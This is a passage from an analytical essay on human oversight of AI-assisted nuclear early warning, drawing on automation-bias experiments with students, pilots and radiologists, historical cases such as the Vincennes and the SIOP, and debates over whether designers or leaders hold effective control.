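If the screen displays only a combined verdict, the officer never learns that the radars found nothing. Even a skilled and skeptical officer would miss this, because the screen gives no sign of a conflict in the data.

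Or the officer sees the empty radar display but assumes the radar must be faulty because the software's confidence level is so high. In this case the officer has the evidence but discounts it because of automation bias.

The officer might instead reason well, taking the empty display seriously and phoning the radar site, but the deadline passes before anyone there can rule out a fault.

Training can help an officer who discounts the radar. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less susceptible to automation bias. It concludes that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the bias. This is good evidence that people in uniform will not simply obey a machine. But training cannot help an officer who never sees the radar data or has no time to use them.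 The study also notes that some of the danger comes from senior leaders' choices about AI rather than individual operators' bias.

### What an override rate measures

The claim is easier to test when expressed as an override rate, the share of wrong machine outputs that the human rejects. If a system wrongly reports an attack in a fraction *f* of crises and its human reviewer has an override rate of *r*, the reviewer accepts a false report in *f* × (1 − *r*) of crises.

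Suppose the system gives a false attack assessment in 1 crisis in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000 crises. A reviewer who rejects 90 percent of false assessments would let one of those 10 through, while a reviewer who rejects 20 percent would let eight through. Both reviewers have the same formal authority, and either would satisfy a rule that requires a human in the loop.

Good peacetime performance is a worry because a more accurate machine can let more false assessments through if the reviewer comes to trust it too much. Suppose engineers halve the error rate to 1 in 2,000, and the reviewer, impressed by the improvement, goes from rejecting 90 percent of the errors to rejecting 20 percent. False assessments now get through in four crises out of 10,000, up from one.

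All these figures are invented, and they refer to reports that pass the reviewer, not to launches. Experiments with pilots and doctors have measured override rates in aviation and medicine.

A high override rate does not by itself show good judgment. A reviewer who rejected every report would have an override rate of 100 percent and never pass on a false alarm, but would also reject every true warning. The president would learn nothing from the satellites and could not use their warning even to get bombers into the air or move to safety. Never launching on warning may be a wise policy, but a government can adopt it without having reviewers reject true reports.

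The value of a confirmation also depends on the share of true warnings that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If that share is 5 percent, confirmation by a reviewer who catches 90 percent of false reports multiplies the odds that the attack is real by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Confirmation by a reviewer who catches 20 percent multiplies them by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. In both cases the president hears that an experienced officer has confirmed the warning, but in the second case this adds little to what the software reported.

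People also make the opposite mistake. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make an error lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made one. *What is Human in Judgment?* finds that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce this aversion to algorithms. A warning center that trained its officers only to be suspicious might make both mistakes more common.

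### Why a second look at the same data adds little

People can catch only the errors that their own evidence reveals. Suppose that of ten false assessments, eight come from bad satellite data, such as an odd reflection of sunlight, and two come from a flaw in the software that interprets the data. A second program that uses the same satellite data might catch 90 percent of the software errors but none of the data errors. It would override only 18 percent of the false assessments, about as few as the reviewer who lets eight false alarms through. A radar check that caught 90 percent of both kinds of error would let through one in ten.

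The American requirement for independent kinds of evidence, which specialists call dual phenomenology, applies to sensors. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should add a "dual algorithm" rule, with two AI systems that have different algorithms and training data. This would help when one program is unreliable, but less if both received the same false reading from the same satellite. It might also fail against an enemy who feeds the sensors misleading signals, since Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that widely used neural networks shared this weakness. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania 2018) makes the more basic recommendation of having several ways to check a system's output against what is actually happening.

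Erskine and Miller also suggest that each of the 18 US intelligence organizations, which often cooperate badly, may end up with its own AI. A leader in a crisis could then receive conflicting assessments. Erskine and Miller treat this mainly as another burden on the leader, and in a ten-minute decision it would be one. But the conflict would also show the leader that at least one system is wrong, and the leader could not simply endorse both assessments. A consolidated recommendation, which they also consider possible, is more worrying. If staff merge the conflicting assessments before the briefing, the leader never sees the disagreement.

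### Being convinced and deciding to launch

One objection is that automated analysis can influence a decision without determining it. A president may fully believe a warning and still decline to launch, perhaps because the submarines will survive anyway, or because killing millions of people in return seems pointless. VRYAN seems to support the objection. Its assessments added to the fears of Soviet leaders, who allegedly put some forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983, but they did not attack.

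AI Frontiers adds that elected leaders would not let an AI pick a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear launch. The comparison is weak, because a president choosing a judge has weeks and many independent sources of advice. Still, people do not simply defer to machines. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop at which analysts, former military advisers and others played through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants tended to trust the AI when it supported their existing views and dismiss it when it did not.

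A single workshop with a prototype simulation is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, it gives limited reassurance, because leaders who already expect an attack would be the most inclined to believe a false warning, and that is when false warnings are most dangerous.

Holders of this view can accept that a president convinced by a warning may still refuse to launch. They argue that the president cannot tell true warnings from false ones, and so will refuse both about equally often. If a president declines half of all convincing warnings, launches on false alarms fall by half, and so do launches in response to real attacks. The drop in launches on false alarms is a large benefit, but the president controls only how often the country launches on warning, not whether a launch responds to a real attack. To control that effectively, the president would need evidence that differs between real attacks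 and false alarms.

I find this reply convincing only where the software hides or outweighs such evidence. Automation can also draw attention to it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends using AI to strengthen human oversight, and a program that highlighted the absence of radar detections would probably raise the override rate.

### Facts that would decide between them

The two sides disagree mostly about facts that nobody has published, such as how often warning crews reject false reports and how often they reject true ones when using their real equipment under time pressure. Exercises could measure both rates if organizers mixed simulated false alarms with simulated real attacks and recorded the crews' answers. If crews rejected most of the false reports and few of the true ones, the claim that analysis settles the decision beforehand would be wrong for that part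 of the chain.

It also matters how often independent evidence arrives in time. This is more likely for a long-range missile than for one fired from a submarine near the coast. Giving up the option to launch under attack would ease the deadline, but Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states appear to be holding on to it more firmly.

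It is hardest to learn what leaders do once they are convinced an attack is real. Petrov doubted the warning when he refused to act on it, putting the odds of a real attack at about even despite the system's highest confidence rating. No one knows how often someone who fully believed the warning would also refuse.

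## The view that control has passed to the system's designers

The people who design a warning system decide what the satellites will measure, which examples the software will learn from and how much evidence will trigger a report. On this view, because they make these choices years before a president hears a convincing warning, they hold the control that the president seems to exercise. James Johnson, a political scientist quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), warns of "baking the biases of states and designers into the algorithmic architecture" of weapons.

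Few writers claim outright that designers control a launch. Most make the weaker claim that designers limit what a leader can know or order, and that anyone investigating a disaster should examine the designers' decisions too. The stronger claim is still worth testing, because governments' pledges to keep a human in the loop mostly concern the people who run the system in a crisis, not the people who built it.

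### Choices that come before the crisis

Designers first choose the sensors. If an attack came from a direction that none of the five American radar sites covered, the president would have only satellite evidence, however skeptical the officers on duty were.

If the software learns from examples, someone also has to choose the examples. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that told wolves from huskies very accurately by checking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Missile-warning software trained on logs of test launches could likewise rely on some feature of tests that an attack would lack.

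Designers write the list of threat categories. A program that must label every track either "missile" or "clutter" has no category for a rocket carrying scientific instruments, and may well label it a missile. Designers also set the alarm threshold, which is the strength of evidence at which the system reports a threat, and decide whether the display shows each sensor's reading or only a combined verdict.

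Finally, the designers choose the default, which is what happens if nobody acts. A warning center could pass every track up the chain unless an officer stops it, or hold every track until an officer forwards it. From 1957 to 1968 the United States had a far more drastic default. Knight-Boyle describes standing orders, code-named Furtherance, for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Commanders who followed them would apparently have struck China even if only the Soviet Union had attacked. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson urged him to change the orders, and he did.

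### Setting the alarm

The alarm threshold is the clearest example of how much a technical setting can determine. If 1 in 1,000 ambiguous signals is a real attack, then a million such signals include 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless signals. The table compares three thresholds that engineers could choose on roughly the same equipment.

| Threshold | Attacks detected | Harmless signals that set off an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Attacks missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
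|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99.9% | 5% | 999 | 49,950 | 1 | about 2% |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 10 | about 9% |
| Tight | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 100 | about 47% |

At the middle setting, the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on only 1 percent of harmless signals. But harmless signals are so much more common that false alarms still outnumber true ones by ten to one. A president who doesn't know where the threshold was set cannot tell whether a reported attack has a 2 percent or a 47 percent chance of being real.

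The figures are invented, and the assumed rate of 1 attack in every 1,000 signals is probably far too high. That rate is close to the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false tracks for every real missile event, but nearly all of those real events are presumably tests or launches in regional wars. If only 1 signal in a million were an attack, an alarm at the middle setting would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caused by an attack.

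There is a standard rule for finding the best threshold. Let the likelihood ratio, *L*, be how many times more probable a signal is during an attack than otherwise. Before the signal arrives, the odds against an attack are 999 to 1, so afterward the odds in favor are *L*/999. Let *A* be the harm done by a false alarm and *M* the harm done by missing an attack. Reporting does less harm on average than staying silent if (*L*/999) × *M* is greater than *A*, which is the same as

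*L* > 999 × *A*/*M*.

The system should report an attack when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against an attack multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a miss. If those odds are 999 to 1 and the two mistakes are equally harmful, the signal must be more than 999 times as probable in an attack as without one. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a ratio of 10 is enough.

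The same reasoning determines which row of the table is best. The tight setting does the least total harm if a miss is less than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The middle setting is best if a miss is between about 100 and 4,400 times as bad, and the loose setting is best above that. Engineers can measure how often their equipment detects test missiles, but they cannot measure whether missing an attack is 50 or 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That depends on how many lives in another country a government will risk to avoid losing its own weapons or people. Whoever sets the threshold makes that value judgment, even if they leave the setting where the contractor put it.

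Designers also have to guess what leaders will do with an alarm. If a president would respond by launching, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If the president would only move to a bunker and send bombers into the air, a false alarm would do much less harm, though the bombers might frighten the other side. By this rule, the Chinese officials who reportedly worry more about a missed attack than a false alarm should choose a looser threshold than American officials would with identical sensors. The president then weighs similar harms again when deciding whether to launch, perhaps without knowing that the designers already have.

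### Accidents that begin in procurement

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) argues that many military accidents begin with the way armed forces buy software, and offers this explanation as an alternative to two established theories.

Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, attributes accidents to the structure of the technology. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and in a "tightly coupled" one, a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Containing fast-spreading faults requires central authority, but puzzling ones need to be handled by local people who understand the equipment. Perrow concluded that some accidents are inevitable because no organization can fully do both. Supporters of high reliability theory are more hopeful. They point to groups such as the crews of American nuclear aircraft carriers,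 which run dangerous equipment safely because they defer to experienced operators and study their own failures.

Ding objects that both theories mostly examine what happens after a system enters service. One study of military aviation mishaps found that designers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that matter for safety while developing the concept. The Pentagon has usually bought software under the waterfall model, in which officials set the requirements first, contractors then design and build, and users test the product near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because contractors build confusing displays and fail to learn how crews will use the system, and because hazards cost too much to fix by the time crews report them. On this theory, accidents come from predictable faults that the buying process left in place.

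One of Ding's cases is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. In backup mode, its navigation system let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering through touch screens, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. When the Navy modernized the system, it did not consult its own specialists in human factors, the study of how people use equipment. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

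This is good evidence that design contributed to the collision, though the crew was also tired and poorly trained. It is weaker evidence that the waterfall model makes accidents more common, because the Pentagon bought most of its software that way, so the model would precede most uneventful years as well as most accidents. Ding partly answers this objection by including a success, flight-planning software that Air Force programmers developed with its users and that worked well in the 2021 Kabul evacuation. But software that schedules flights differs in many ways from software that guides missiles. Ding also deliberately picked accidents, including the Patriot shootings of 2003, that other scholars use to illustrate the rival theories, which makes the test harder to pass.

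### The *Vincennes*

The case closest to a launch decision involved the cruiser USS *Vincennes*. On July 3, 1988, the ship was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, responding to reports that speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar screen.

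The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked and classified aircraft automatically. Ding reports that, according to the official investigation, Aegis gave the crew accurate altitude data showing that the plane was climbing like an airliner. The crew nonetheless reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacker might.

The display gave the altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and remembers "literally screaming" at a supervisor about it. The managers reasonably objected that the screen was already crowded, that operators might have too much to read, and that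 the radar's beam could make the calculation unreliable. They also said the Navy had never asked for an indicator. In Jaffe's account, the Navy's advice came from senior officers who had not operated such systems, and the Navy reviewed RCA's written specification in one meeting of a few hours.

More realistic tests might have exposed the problem. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that crews testing Aegis could work out roughly where the simulated threats would come from, when they would arrive, and what type they would be. Its auditors finished interviewing people before the shooting, so hindsight did not influence the answers.

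Nobody has established why the crew thought the airliner was descending. Captain Kristen Dotterway, who reconstructed the events in a 1992 thesis, suggested that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Operators who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. If so, Jaffe's indicator would have shown the Navy plane's descent and made the crew more certain that the airliner was descending. An alert that the track number had changed would have helped. Alternatively, an operator may have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

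These explanations concern different faults in the display. The crew's conduct also mattered. The captain had been chasing Iranian gunboats, which added to the time pressure, and one of the officers directing the ship's weapons reportedly used a computer screen to hold sticky notes. The designers made the mistake more likely, but the captain could still have held fire.

### The planners who wrote the options

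War planners have shaped presidents' choices since the first atomic bombs. On April 25, 1945, Harry Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks, read a memorandum from General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project. Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." Some historians conclude that Truman inherited the decision more than he made it, though Knight-Boyle adds that he could have prevented the bombings.

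By the early 1960s planners had written a detailed nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) describes its first version as a plan for a single massive strike on the Soviet Union and its bloc. John Kennedy had doubts about the plan, and in September 1961 Gen. Taylor sent the military Kennedy's questions and a list of the plan's alleged weaknesses (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer*). One was that it was "difficult if not impossible" to vary the strikes by leaving out planned targets. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Kennedy also wondered whether planners could design attacks that spared cities.

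In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara*, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the defense secretary on the chiefs' behalf that controlled response and pauses for negotiation would weaken deterrence and "increase the risk of defeat." Lemnitzer also told Kennedy he could not carry out the plan without consulting the Defense Department, according to a 1962 memorandum quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. For that reason, Kennedy's emergency briefcase lacked certain information, whose nature is still classified. Kennedy depended on the Pentagon to use his formal authority over nuclear weapons.

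Kennedy's administration divided the plan into five options, three for striking first and two for retaliating. In 1971 the smaller retaliatory option would have used about 3,200 weapons against 2,100 sites, and the larger about 4,000 weapons against 6,400 sites. A president could also withhold attacks on some targets, such as command centers in Moscow or the whole of China. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were startled when they learned of these options a week after the inauguration in January 1969. Kissinger pressed for smaller ones, but the Joint Chiefs argued in a report that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Nixon did not sign an order for a "wide range" of limited options until early 1974, and Burr calls the Pentagon's effort to supply them "not altogether successful."

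The SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, is better evidence for the view than the *Vincennes*, because its planners knew what they were leaving out and defended those omissions against two presidents. Under the plan, Nixon could choose whether to start a nuclear war but had little say over its size. But the planners controlled only the options and could not make Nixon pick one. They also slowly gave way once a president insisted.

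Presidents now have a regular way to influence the plans. The president issues written guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs turn it into more specific instructions, and planners at Strategic Command select targets and weapons to match. A new president can write new guidance or keep a predecessor's. Presidents who take this work seriously help design their own future options.

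Software could change who drafts the president's strike options. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that decision aids built on language models "dynamically shape operational outcomes" by proposing and refining courses of action in real time. If Strategic Command put a language model into the planning tools it is developing, the model's training would help determine which options the president saw.

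### Tracking, tracing and certification

Philosophers have tried to define what it would take for a designer to be in control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. A commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the phrase too vague and proposes "mindful" instead of "meaningful." Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. They build on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

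The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. A warning system should report an attack if, and only if, there is one. The program that looked for snow fails this test even though its answers were usually right. As for moral reasons, if a commander would call off a strike because children were present, the system should change its behavior when they are.

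The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and knows that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink, which the driver made while sober.

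Neither condition requires the relevant person to be the operator. A system can pass by tracking the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators. By this definition, a warning system could be under meaningful human control even if the president had no idea how it worked. That may be enough to avoid a gap in responsibility, but it does not give the president effective control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold users responsible, arguing that pilots should check before a flight whether the cockpit will let them do their duty, and that designers must make such checks possible. By the same reasoning, a president who never asked in peacetime how often the warning system was wrong would bear some responsibility for trusting it in a crisis.

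Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, also thinks the important human control often comes early. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings discusses the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The weapon was guided to the coordinates it was given, but the CIA had supplied the wrong ones and reviewers had missed the error. The person releasing the bomb could hardly have corrected it. Cummings concludes that the most meaningful control lies in deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

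Cummings therefore proposes "meaningful human certification" in two layers. Officials would certify that a target is legitimate, and engineers and the military would have to prove that an autonomous weapon identifies such targets better than people do. Deveraux (2026), in a US military monograph, also makes certification a main part of policy on these weapons. In 2019 Cummings thought engineers could not yet certify weapons that relied on machine learning, because they could not predict the software's mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. Image recognition has improved greatly since then.

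To show with 95 percent confidence that a nuclear warning system falsely reports an attack in fewer than 1 crisis in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 crises without a false report. Even with better software, they would have to simulate nearly all of them, so the people who wrote the simulations would decide what an attack and a false alarm look like. If they left out a kind of false alarm, the system could pass every test and still report an attack when that kind occurred.

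### Whether control has moved or dispersed

Designers have much influence, but effective control also requires an informed judgment about the particular case, and designers do not know the crisis in which leaders will use their system. At the middle threshold in the table, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, which gives a 9 percent chance of attack if 1 signal in 1,000 is an attack. If a war is under way and intelligence already suggests a 1 in 10 chance, the same alarm raises it to about 92 percent. Only people who know about the war can supply that starting figure. Warning officers already seem to take such context into account, since Knight-Boyle writes that they would be especially likely to notify the president if the country were already in a crisis.

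Designers can control how often mistakes happen. Engineers who cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent prevent nine out of ten false alarms, without knowing which ones. Over many signals that gives them a lot of power, and even in a single crisis it changes the risk of disaster tenfold. But they cannot recognize that a particular report on the president's desk is false and withdraw it.

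The people who build warning systems also do not intend the outcome. RCA's managers wanted a readable screen, and nobody there wanted to shoot down an airliner. Someone who drops a cigarette in a dry forest may cause a fire without controlling it. But the war planners wanted large strikes and designed the plan accordingly. The claim that control has passed to the designers therefore fits the war planners better than it fits the engineers who build warning systems.

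These systems also have many designers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon program to link sensors and commanders across the armed services. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control, and the companies developing tools for the program include Sierra Nevada, Splunk, Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton. One firm might write the software that combines sensor data, while another designs the screen that displays the results. A government office might set the threshold, and a fourth group might write the procedure for calling the president. Each could do its job properly without anyone knowing how the parts would work together in a crisis.

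Control can therefore be lost without passing to anyone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility for using the weapon but overestimate what it can do. Nobody both understands the system and expects to answer for it, so the tracing condition fails. With Aegis, the knowledge and authority needed to prevent the mistake were similarly split among several people. Jaffe saw the danger but could not change the display. His managers could change it but had no request from the Navy, and the *Vincennes* crew decided whether to fire without seeing the trend.

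Even if this objection is right, the president does not regain control. Dispersed control makes the problem worse, because a president could at least question or replace a single identifiable designer. How far control disperses probably depends on the organization. One office that approved the threshold, the display and the calling procedure together, and tested them with the crews, would come much closer to having the control that this view attributes to designers.

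### Blame and control

Who gets blamed after an accident doesn't reliably show who was in control, though people often infer one from the other. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

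Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error.

Elish also examines Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the plane. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on that aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

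Certification can add to the problem. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified warning before handing over control, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. If the software meets its standard and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. To avoid this, Cummings's proposal would need to include tests of how well people and software perform together. Cummings would also end the rule that protects American weapons makers from liability for battlefield accidents, which might give them more reason to care about the result.

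The Navy's response to the *McCain* collision shows that blame for an accident can fall on a system's operators rather than its designers. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the people and organizations responsible for the software faced no such penalty. It kept working with the contractor, Northrop Grumman, on simpler touch screens and physical throttles.

Blame sometimes falls on the machine or its manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the public hears of an accident at once and investigators have not yet studied the design.

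A launch on a false warning would be an extreme case of a person being blamed for the failure of an automated system they only partly controlled. Everyone would know immediately who had given the order, and there might be no one left to investigate the software. The president would be blamed, because only the president can order a launch. It would be wrong to infer from this that the president had full control, and just as wrong to conclude that the engineers had whatever control the president lacked.

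## Do people reject wrong machine output when time is short? Evidence from cockpits and clinics

No government publishes how often its warning crews reject a false report of attack. Psychologists and medical researchers have measured something similar by giving pilots, students and doctors an automated aid designed to be wrong in some cases. These experiments are the best available evidence on whether people who can reject a machine's output do so when they should.

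Studies of pilots and clinicians using automated aids yield two figures that are easy to confuse. Average accuracy is the share of all cases that people get right with the aid, including the many in which the aid is right. The override rate is how often people reject the aid's output when it is wrong. McGuire's claim that AI should make early warning much better is about average accuracy, while the claim that automated analysis settles the launch decision beforehand is about the override rate. An aid can improve average accuracy even if people rarely catch its mistakes, so evidence for one claim need not count against the other.

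### Students with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work published in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment that separates the two figures. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the correct button whenever the plane passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into the red.

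Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and the map never were.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
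| 12 on which the aid was wrong | 5.6 (47%) | 11.8 (99%) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The monitor improved students' performance over all 100 events but made it much worse on the 12 it got wrong. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (commission errors), so they overrode about 35 percent of them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the gap between the two groups a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design.

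The aid raised accuracy by about 13 points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was wrong. At those rates, an aid helps on average unless it is wrong in more than about one case in five. An aid that was wrong once in 100 cases would raise average accuracy by 12 points, and the students' weakness at catching its errors would barely affect their scores. The exact break-even point is unreliable because the unaided students did better on the 12 events where the aid was wrong than on the other 88, so those 12 may have been unusually easy. But the same arithmetic applies to a warning system, so its average accuracy is almost no guide to the rare case that matters.

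The students guessed that the monitor's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so they didn't follow it out of great faith. Those who felt that the monitor took over responsibility for watching the gauges followed more of its wrong instructions.

### Pilots and a false fire alert

Professional pilots have also acted on wrong machine output, though they have more skill and more at stake than students who fly a simulator for course credit. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots through simulated flights in a "glass cockpit," where computer screens replace most of the dials. During one flight the alerting system reported an engine fire that did not exist, while the other engine readings were normal. Every pilot who faced the alert shut the engine down.

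Pilots gave a much more careful answer when asked about such a case on a questionnaire. They thought an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that throttling back the engine would be safer than shutting it down. This gap between what people say and what they do is a reason to be wary of interviews with officials who are sure they would question a machine.

Worse, about two thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never been there. If an investigator had asked why they acted, they would have said that several indications agreed. A warning center officer with a similar false memory could honestly tell the president that other evidence supported the satellite report.

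The experiment has limits as a model of a launch decision. It had no group of pilots flying without the alerting system, though pilots with normal readings and no alert would have been very unlikely to shut down an engine. More important, crews drill for engine fires, a large jet can fly on one engine, and shutting down a healthy one is a serious mistake but seldom a fatal one. A pilot might reasonably act first and check later, which is impossible with a missile launch.

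### Why people go along

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and traced the effect mainly to attention. People handling several tasks at once look less often at the raw readings behind an automated output, and sometimes look without taking them in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. They concluded that practice does not cure it and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

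Skitka's second experiment partly contradicts the last point. In it, 144 students flew the simulator, 48 alone and the rest in pairs, with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some students were told that they could check the aid against the gauges, and others were told that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

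The students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training and 3.31 for those ordered to check. They rejected about 57 percent of the wrong instructions, while the other two groups rejected about 36 and 45 percent respectively. So training can help, although even the best group accepted more than four wrong instructions in ten. Nothing tested reduced omission errors, and the "Verify" label had no measurable effect on either kind of error.

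Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone, although two people who each caught 40 percent of the errors independently would together catch 64 percent. This may be because each relied on the other or because both were watching the same announcements. The partner also had to do multiplication problems, as a stand-in for a copilot's other duties, which probably made errors harder to catch. The American warning chain relies on several people between the sensors and the president to catch different mistakes, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will.

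"Over-reliance" may be the wrong word for some of these errors. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied computer prompts in health care, object that it suggests a fault of character and leads managers to prescribe more training, which does not address every cause. If an alerting system usually catches real problems, its silence is evidence that nothing is wrong, and a sensible person will give it some weight. They will occasionally miss a problem that the system also missed, even if relying on the system works well over many cases. The remedy in such cases is to change the evidence they receive, or to use a human reader whose weaknesses differ from the machine's.

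### Radiologists and computer prompts

Alberdi and colleagues found the same pattern in breast screening in 2004. Twenty film readers used software that marks suspicious areas to examine mammograms from 60 women, half of whom had cancer. Another 19 examined the same films without it. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers.

Readers using the software detected 21 percent of the cancers it had failed to mark, while readers without it detected 46 percent. These were hard cases, and unaided readers missed more than half of them. The software therefore accounts for the 25-point difference, not for all of the 79 percent that its users missed. An override rate measured without an unaided group does not separate deference to the machine from the difficulty of the task.

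In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, mostly from health care. In the few trials they could pool, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. This effect is much smaller than the one in the cockpit, probably because doctors in many of these trials formed their own view of the case first, and because some would have made the wrong decision anyway.

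Recent software suggests a full rating, while older software only marked a spot. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment on the newer kind in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

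| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A correct rating in the last column means that the radiologist rejected the wrong suggestion, so these figures are roughly override rates. They are a little low if some radiologists rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong rating. The inexperienced readers' rate is almost exactly the 20 percent given to the weak reviewer in the earlier invented example.

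The inexperienced radiologists agreed with about 80 percent of correct suggestions and up to 80 percent of wrong ones, so their agreement was almost no evidence that a suggestion was correct. The very experienced ones agreed with 82 percent of correct suggestions and at most 54.5 percent of wrong ones. Their agreement would multiply the odds that a suggestion was correct by about 1.5, far less than people expect from a specialist's second opinion.

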